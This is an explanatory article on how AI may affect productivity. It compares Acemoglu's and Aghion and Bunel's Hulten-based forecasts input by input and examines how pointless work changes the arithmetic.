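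Official figures can't easily settle the matter because the US accounts have no separate line for AI. *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts* therefore estimates the effect indirectly. Its main model suggests that AI raises productivity and saves on inputs, but the result is less robust under a different assumption about when AI became widespread. This weakness matters because the dispute with the Board's staff is largely about timing.

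Goldman Sachs found no meaningful link between AI and productivity across the whole economy, though it did find a gain of about 30% in two specific uses (Lichtenberg, 2026). St. Louis Fed staff estimated a 25% chance that the US was in a period of high productivity growth in early 2026, according to the bank's *How Should the Promise of Higher Productivity Growth Change the Reality*. Federal Reserve chair Kevin Warsh told Congress in July that AI had so far made workers "a bit more productive" (Fortune, 2026).

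### One formula and two forecasts

Economists who forecast the next decade disagree by much more than those who study the last three years. Daron Acemoglu predicted that AI would raise total factor productivity by 0.66% in ten years. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel predicted 6.8%, about ten times as much, with the same formula. It is an application of Hulten's theorem:

productivity gain = cost share of the affected tasks × average cost saving on them

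The affected share is the share of the economy's tasks that AI could help with, multiplied by the share of those tasks that are worth automating. The average cost saving is the saving on labour multiplied by labour's share of the cost, because AI in this model does not reduce other costs, such as offices and computers. The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* sets out the inputs side by side.

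| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that AI could help with, as a share of GDP | 20% | 60% | 3.0 |
| Share of those worth automating | 23% | 50% | 2.2 |
| Average saving in labour cost | 27% | 40% | 1.5 |
| Labour's share of the cost | 53.5% | 57% | 1.07 |
| Gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% | 10 |

Acemoglu estimates that AI affects tasks making up 4.6% of the economy (20% × 23%), with an average saving of 14.4% (27% × 53.5%). Multiplying the two gives 0.66%. Aghion and Bunel use an affected share of 30% and an average saving of 22.8%, which gives 6.8%.

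The forecasts differ mostly in how much of the economy's work AI will change, by a factor of 6.5, and much less in how well it will do that work, by a factor of 1.6. If Acemoglu had changed only the figure for exposed tasks to the higher one, his forecast would have been 2.0%. Also using the higher share of tasks worth automating would have raised it to 4.3%, and then using the larger cost saving would have raised it to 6.4%.

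(Both sides have published other numbers. Acemoglu's 0.53% allows for later uses of AI being harder than the early ones, and Aghion and Bunel's range of 0.8 to 1.3 points a year comes from comparing AI with electricity and computers.)

Acemoglu's inputs look low now. His 23% came from a study of computer vision, where a firm might have to build a system for its own premises, while a chatbot needs much less setup. His 27% is the average of a 40% gain for writers and a 14% gain for support agents, both using models that newer ones have long since surpassed. By mid-2026, generative AI was assisting 6.3% of American work hours, more than the 4.6% of tasks he allowed for over ten years. Assisted hours and automated tasks are different measures, since someone who asks a chatbot one question counts as using it, but the comparison makes his figure look like a lower bound. The 6.3% is still far below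 Aghion and Bunel's 30%.

Figures like 27% also leave out any extra time that readers and reviewers spend on AI-assisted work. Counting it would lower both Aghion and Bunel's forecast and Acemoglu's. But the formula covers only cost savings on existing tasks, so it leaves out work that nobody did before, such as the online retailer's answers to shoppers, and better work that takes just as long.

The Stone Center also includes three six-year scenarios to 2030 by Anton Korinek and co-authors. Productivity rises by 0.7% in the modest scenario, 3.1% in the substantial one and 13.4% in the extreme one. In the extreme scenario, AI affects half the economy's tasks and firms use it for 60% of those. The annual forecasts compare with the executives' expectations as follows.

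| Forecast | Percentage points a year |
|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 0.07 |
| Korinek and co-authors, modest | 0.12 |
| Executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues | About 0.5 |
| Korinek and co-authors, substantial | 0.51 |
| Aghion and Bunel | 0.68 |
| Korinek and co-authors, extreme | 2.10 |

The comparison is loose, because the executives were thinking of sales per employee, which also rises when a firm buys more equipment. Still, they seem to expect something closer to Aghion and Bunel's forecast than to Acemoglu's, and even the 0.29% gain they reported for the past three years is slightly faster than the pace Acemoglu forecast.

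### Pointless work in the formula

The formula weights a task by its cost, whether or not anyone needs the task done. Suppose a firm has 100 people who each work 40 hours a week, or 4,000 hours in all. They spend 200 of those hours, or 5%, on internal reports, and AI cuts that time by 60%. The formula gives a gain of 5% × 60%, or 3%, before allowing for other costs. The firm now has 120 spare hours a week, and its actual gain depends on how it uses them.

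| Where the 120 hours go | If people use the reports | If nobody reads them |
|---|---|---|
| Other useful work | About 3% more output | About 3% more output |
| Rest at the desk | No more output | No more output |
| More of the same reports | Up to about 3%, if readers want more | No more output |

Time saved on a useless report therefore counts in full if the hours go into useful work, and not at all otherwise. Hulten's theorem assumes they do, because it describes an economy where labour moves to wherever it is worth its wage, so any hour saved is a gain. The move can be between firms. If a small Danish company hires one clerk fewer, the country gets the gain if the clerk finds equally useful work elsewhere, but not if she stays unemployed.

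Some pointless work among the new tasks need not lower these forecasts. Suppose 8% of all working hours are pointless, and people divide their saved time between useful and pointless work in the same proportions as the rest of their week. Then 8% of the saved time is wasted, but so were 8% of the original hours, so useful hours and output rise by the same percentage as total hours. A constant share of pointless work therefore reduces a country's output without changing its growth rate.

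A rising share of pointless work, however, could cancel the gains from AI. If the share grew from 8% to 8.6% of hours over the decade, it would wipe out the whole gain that Acemoglu predicted. Cancelling Aghion and Bunel's larger gain would take a rise to about 14%. No existing survey could detect the increase that sceptics need to cancel the smaller gain, but people would probably notice pointless work growing by about three-quarters in ten years. In the European surveys, which predate generative AI, the share was falling.

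Forecasts about AI leave out the possible gain from replacing pointless work with useful work. By the same arithmetic, if 8% of a country's working hours were pointless, moving all of them into ordinary useful work would raise output by almost 9%, more than Aghion and Bunel expect from ten years of AI. No country could do that in practice, because nobody has identified all the pointless hours and the people working them would need useful work to move into.
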